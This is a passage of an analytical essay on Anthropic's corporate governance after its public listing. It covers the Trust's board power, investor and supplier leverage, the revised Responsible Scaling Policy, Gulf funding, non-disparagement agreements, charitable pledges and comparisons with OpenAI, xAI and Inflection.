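The exception seems to be new. In October, loops listed four directors elected by the Trust under the September charter and didn't mention needing a committee's consent. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the founders gained votes through the listing but the Trust kept its majority on the board. The Trust does still have a majority of the seats, but it seems to have lost its free choice of the fourth director, and without a fourth director it can't be sure of winning a vote.

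### Investors, votes and contracts

After the listing, outside investors had a great deal of money in the company but little formal say. Before it, preferred shareholders elected one director. Under earlier versions of the charter, that director could approve certain matters in place of 61% of the board, according to loops. The November charter reserves no such seat, and Series A holders no longer appear as a separate class. The founders' majority decides the general vote for all three seats outside the Trust's control.

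Some early investors never had voting shares, including Sam Bankman-Fried, who invested mostly through FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and its estate sold the stake in 2024. Because non-voting preferred stock did not count toward the thresholds for changing the Trust, the buyers could not use the stake to control the Trust.

Anthropic later raised far larger sums. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) counted $11 billion raised over five rounds by December 2024, and Mowshowitz put the total at $141 billion in October 2026. The listing brought in about $81 billion from the public offering, before the underwriters bought extra shares, and $26 billion from a private sale to seven companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven received Class N shares, so Microsoft and Nvidia gained no general vote through the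 sale.

Amazon and Google are two of the largest outside holders. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, puts Amazon at 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google at 13.4%, all of it Class N. Class N shares carry no general votes. If Amazon or Google sold to unaffiliated buyers, the shares would generally become Class A and gain votes, but only as part of the 49.9% of votes that all Class A holders share.

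Amazon's 14.6% stake, which gives it no general vote, looks inconsistent with Rijo's report that the stake is capped at 12%. The two percentages are most likely measured against different totals. Amazon's 14.6% of about 13.1 billion outstanding shares is about 1.9 billion shares. The fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which includes promised stock, implies roughly 18 billion shares at $83 each. Amazon would hold about 10.6% of those, which is within a 12% cap measured the same way. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since the cap might instead apply only to certain kinds of stock or certain conversions.

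Amazon and Google have stronger leverage as suppliers and lenders. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner, according to a 2026 funding announcement on the investor GIC's site. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports, although the targets are redacted in the filed contract. If Anthropic held back a profitable model, it could find such targets harder to meet, which would put financial pressure on the board without Google having to cast a vote.

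Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Such contracts also set the milestones for releasing money and the consequences of unpaid rent. They don't let a supplier dismiss a trustee or elect a director, and Zinner cautions that they are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

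The listing loosened some of these ties. Google and AMD bought shares, which turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash that Anthropic now holds regardless of the conditions. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, more than enough to cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after 30 September 2026. But its longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure.

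## What the record shows when money and mission pull apart

Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's commitment will come when public benefit "becomes costly". She wondered whether American companies would rethink their guardrails if they faced competition from Chinese open-source models that will answer almost anything. Anthropic has already faced some smaller tests. In most of them its executives made or announced the decision, and what the trustees did is unknown.

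### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 to set out which safeguards must accompany more capable models. The policy was voluntary. Its central promise, as described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

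The policy also gives the trustees most of their say over safety. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve each report and make the "ultimate determination" about releasing or developing models. The board and the Trust have these roles:

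| Matter | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the policy | Approves them | Gives its views |
| Ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after the two officers approve it | Receives it after the two officers approve it |
| Risk Report that leans heavily on comparisons with rivals | Must approve it | Must approve it |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Gives its views on the reviewer | Can request a review and must approve the reviewer |
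| Staff reports of breaches | Receives quarterly updates | No stated role |

Version 2.2, from May 2025, required the two officers to send their decision and the reports behind it to the board and the Trust before going ahead. Version 3.4 requires them only to share a Risk Report "promptly" after approving it, and the reports no longer accompany each release. When Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks, but the policy doesn't require it to show the trustees that analysis first. The trustees get regular briefings, which may include the same information.

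The power in the third row of the table is the closest the trustees have to a veto. It applies when Anthropic argues that a dangerous model adds little risk because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the trustees can refuse to approve the report. But the policy doesn't specify who judges how large a role the argument plays, so the officers who approve the report may end up judging it themselves. The board also only has to consult the Trust before rewriting the rule.

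The most contested revision was version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. It replaced the general promise to pause with two sets of goals: plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Two commitments to delay remain, both for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

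Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances too, and Anthropic now promises in the policy to "strongly consider" it.

Firstpost described the change as weakening one of the company's cornerstone safety pledges. The obvious charge is that Anthropic dropped the promise once keeping it might have become expensive. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that raises the alarm.

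Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace, while Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive, in a remark to TIME quoted by Semafor, asked what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead".

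This argument is serious but not new, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Anthropic concedes in the revised policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

Under the policy's rules, version 3.0 needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the Trust. Anthropic did not announce that Trust-appointed directors held a majority until April, so the trustees had probably not appointed most of the directors who voted. Semafor attributes a remark against "tying [ourselves] to the mast" to an unnamed board member. The trustees' advice is not public. In late April, version 3.2 gave the trustees the right to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. They may have bargained for those powers, or the company may have offered them after the criticism.

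Mowshowitz found much the same position in the October prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators embedded in the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thought the filing played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, which is strange if the charter is meant to warn investors about those costs.

In the same week as version 3.0, though, Anthropic did put revenue at risk by refusing to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened far more business than the contract itself. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the dispute had arguably drawn attention to Anthropic's PBC status, which could lead some investors to discount the stock. Chief executive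 Dario Amodei announced the refusal, and it is unknown what part, if any, the directors or trustees played in it. The episode is good evidence that Amodei is willing to lose money on a point of principle, but weak evidence about how well the governance structure would work under a chief executive who isn't, which is the situation it was designed for.

### Money from the Gulf

When FTX's estate was selling its stake in Anthropic in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The exclusion did not cover all Gulf investors. An arm of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's state investment company, bought the largest block for about $500 million.

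In July 2025, WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He wanted the investors to have financial stakes but no control. He still opposed building large AI training centres in the region, because they would give authoritarian governments power over the technology.

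Amodei saw that his distinction had a weakness, because investors without votes can still gain influence if a company hopes they will invest again. He also expected critics to call the company hypocritical, because he had often argued in public that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. A board normally has to approve share sales of that size, so the directors presumably agreed. In September, two of the five directors were Trust appointees. It is unknown whether either objected or whether anyone asked the trustees.

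The purpose clause doesn't forbid any of this, and a director could defend it as a way to keep a careful company at the frontier. But the same reasoning could justify almost any source of capital, and Anthropic used a version of it again when it dropped the promise to pause. There is no public sign that Gulf investors have influenced a decision about a model, and they have little formal power to do so because the founders hold a voting majority.

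### Agreements not to criticise the company

Trustees and directors depend on staff to tell them when something is wrong. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. At the end of June, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked people to sign non-disparagement agreements and to keep those agreements secret.

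Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied within days. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity but had included them in some severance agreements, and he conceded that even this conflicted with its mission. He said that the company had begun removing the terms in June, that former employees could disclose that they had signed, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns.

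Anthropic corrected this quickly and fairly completely. But it had kept the agreements private until a scandal at its rival made the subject embarrassing, and the public pressure came from an outsider. Nobody has disclosed whether the trustees knew about the agreements or asked for the change.

The RSP now bars non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and any non-disparagement clause must let them disclose that it exists. Anthropic also promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy. If a report is true and involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board. The policy does not require it to notify the trustees, who would have to learn of the report from a director, in a briefing or by asking.

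Going public may help more. Gadinis told Ortutay that the listing would bring out much more information, because companies want investors' trust and must also obey securities law. He thought this incentive to disclose could be as powerful as Anthropic's other mechanisms. It works best for risks that worry investors, and an employee's doubts about a profitable model may not worry them until something goes wrong.

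### Giving the money away

Fortune (2026) reported that the Amodeis and five other Anthropic co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The company refers instead to 80% of their *equity holdings*, which is nearly the same for people whose fortunes are mostly Anthropic stock.

Employees can also pledge shares, and the company matches their pledges. About half take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The matching programme cost $541 million in 2025, according to the prospectus as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Token Runner discloses that its site is built with Claude.

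In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that 5% of its shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The prospectus puts the contribution at 846,840,960 Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price.

Anthropic said the pledges, the match and the fund would together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. It gave no breakdown, but the share counts allow a rough one. The seven founders who control the Class F share own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, and 80% of those is about 8% of the fully diluted total. Subtracting that 8% and the fund's 5% from the 20% leaves around 7% for employees' pledges and the company's match.

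The board may, at its discretion, add shares worth up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the stock rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price. At a listing price of $83, the first three milestones would be about $125, $187 and $280, and the stock must stay above each for most of a 120-day trading period.

Anthropic's board also controls the fund, which is a wholly owned subsidiary, not an independent charity. Token Runner found that the directors decide what the fund pays out and to whom until the board approves a governance structure for it. They may also sell or transfer its shares. The announcement made the contribution subject to stockholder approval, but eight days later the prospectus reported it as complete without mentioning a vote. The announcement also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but the prospectus omits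 that promise.

The charitable giving does not constrain how Anthropic builds or releases models. The fund's shares carry no general vote, and the people who might receive its money have no say over the company. The giving may even encourage releases, since a higher share price means more money for good causes, and a director could sincerely count that as a reason to release a profitable model.

The pledges still matter as evidence of motive. Someone who expects to keep a fifth of a fortune has less to gain personally from a reckless decision than someone who expects to keep all of it. But a fifth of these fortunes is still billions of dollars, and founders who believe that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead have a reason to keep going however much they donate.

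### When OpenAI's board used its power

The best-known test of a mission-driven board took place at OpenAI in November 2023, when a nonprofit controlled the company and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to maximise investors' returns. On 17 November they used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They reversed the decision within five days.

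After four OpenAI directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud supplier, offered them jobs. Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion was in doubt. Reuters reported that the board also approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

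Altman returned to OpenAI without anyone having to amend a document or win a lawsuit. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but they couldn't make the staff work for anyone else, and without its staff the company was worth little to the mission or to investors. The directors also gave few details of their reasons, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares.

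Anthropic's trustees would face an extra step, because they would have to install new directors before anyone confronted the executives. Most employees own stock, and many probably joined because they trusted the founders. But a workforce that cares about safety might still side with the trustees, especially if the trustees could point to published evidence. Their right to commission an outside review could therefore be more useful than it looks, if they use it before the dispute begins.

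In 2024, TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel had assured investors that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. The assurance was a natural one to give nervous investors, but it could weaken the Trust, which is supposed to make executives think twice and can do so only if they believe the trustees might one day act.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its business became a PBC, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the equity and the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. In return for not opposing the plan, they obtained several commitments:

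- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes.

These commitments go further than Anthropic's balancing duty, which gives the mission no priority. Public officials can also go to court if OpenAI breaks its undertakings or the Foundation strays from its charitable purpose. At Anthropic, enforcement falls to the company and its larger shareholders. A state attorney general could sue Anthropic under consumer protection or other general laws, but no known agreement gives any attorney general a role in its governance. OpenAI is therefore subject to stronger outside enforcement, although Axios called Anthropic's public-benefit commitment a bigger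 deal than OpenAI's foundation.

Anthropic has one clear advantage over OpenAI in that its trustees do not sit on the board they oversee. When OpenAI restructured, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the business, so the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves.

### xAI and Inflection

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it. One of Musk's lawyers seems to have missed the change, because a later court filing in the case against OpenAI still described xAI as a benefit corporation. Musk controlled the company and no longer wanted the label, so the change didn't require pressure from staff or investors. At Anthropic, the board would have to propose such a change first, a protection xAI does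 not appear to have had.

Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation (PBC), had raised about $1.5 billion, partly from Microsoft. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its roughly 70 employees, and agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Microsoft did not have to buy the company or persuade its board to abandon the public benefit. Inflection's investors got their money back, and the company remained a PBC but turned from its consumer chatbot to selling software to businesses.

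Microsoft had offered OpenAI's staff a similar way out four months earlier. Anthropic is far too large for a rival to hire all its staff, and after its listing it needs rescuing much less than Inflection did. A rival could more realistically hire a few dozen senior researchers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have the money to do so, own Anthropic shares and are building competing models.
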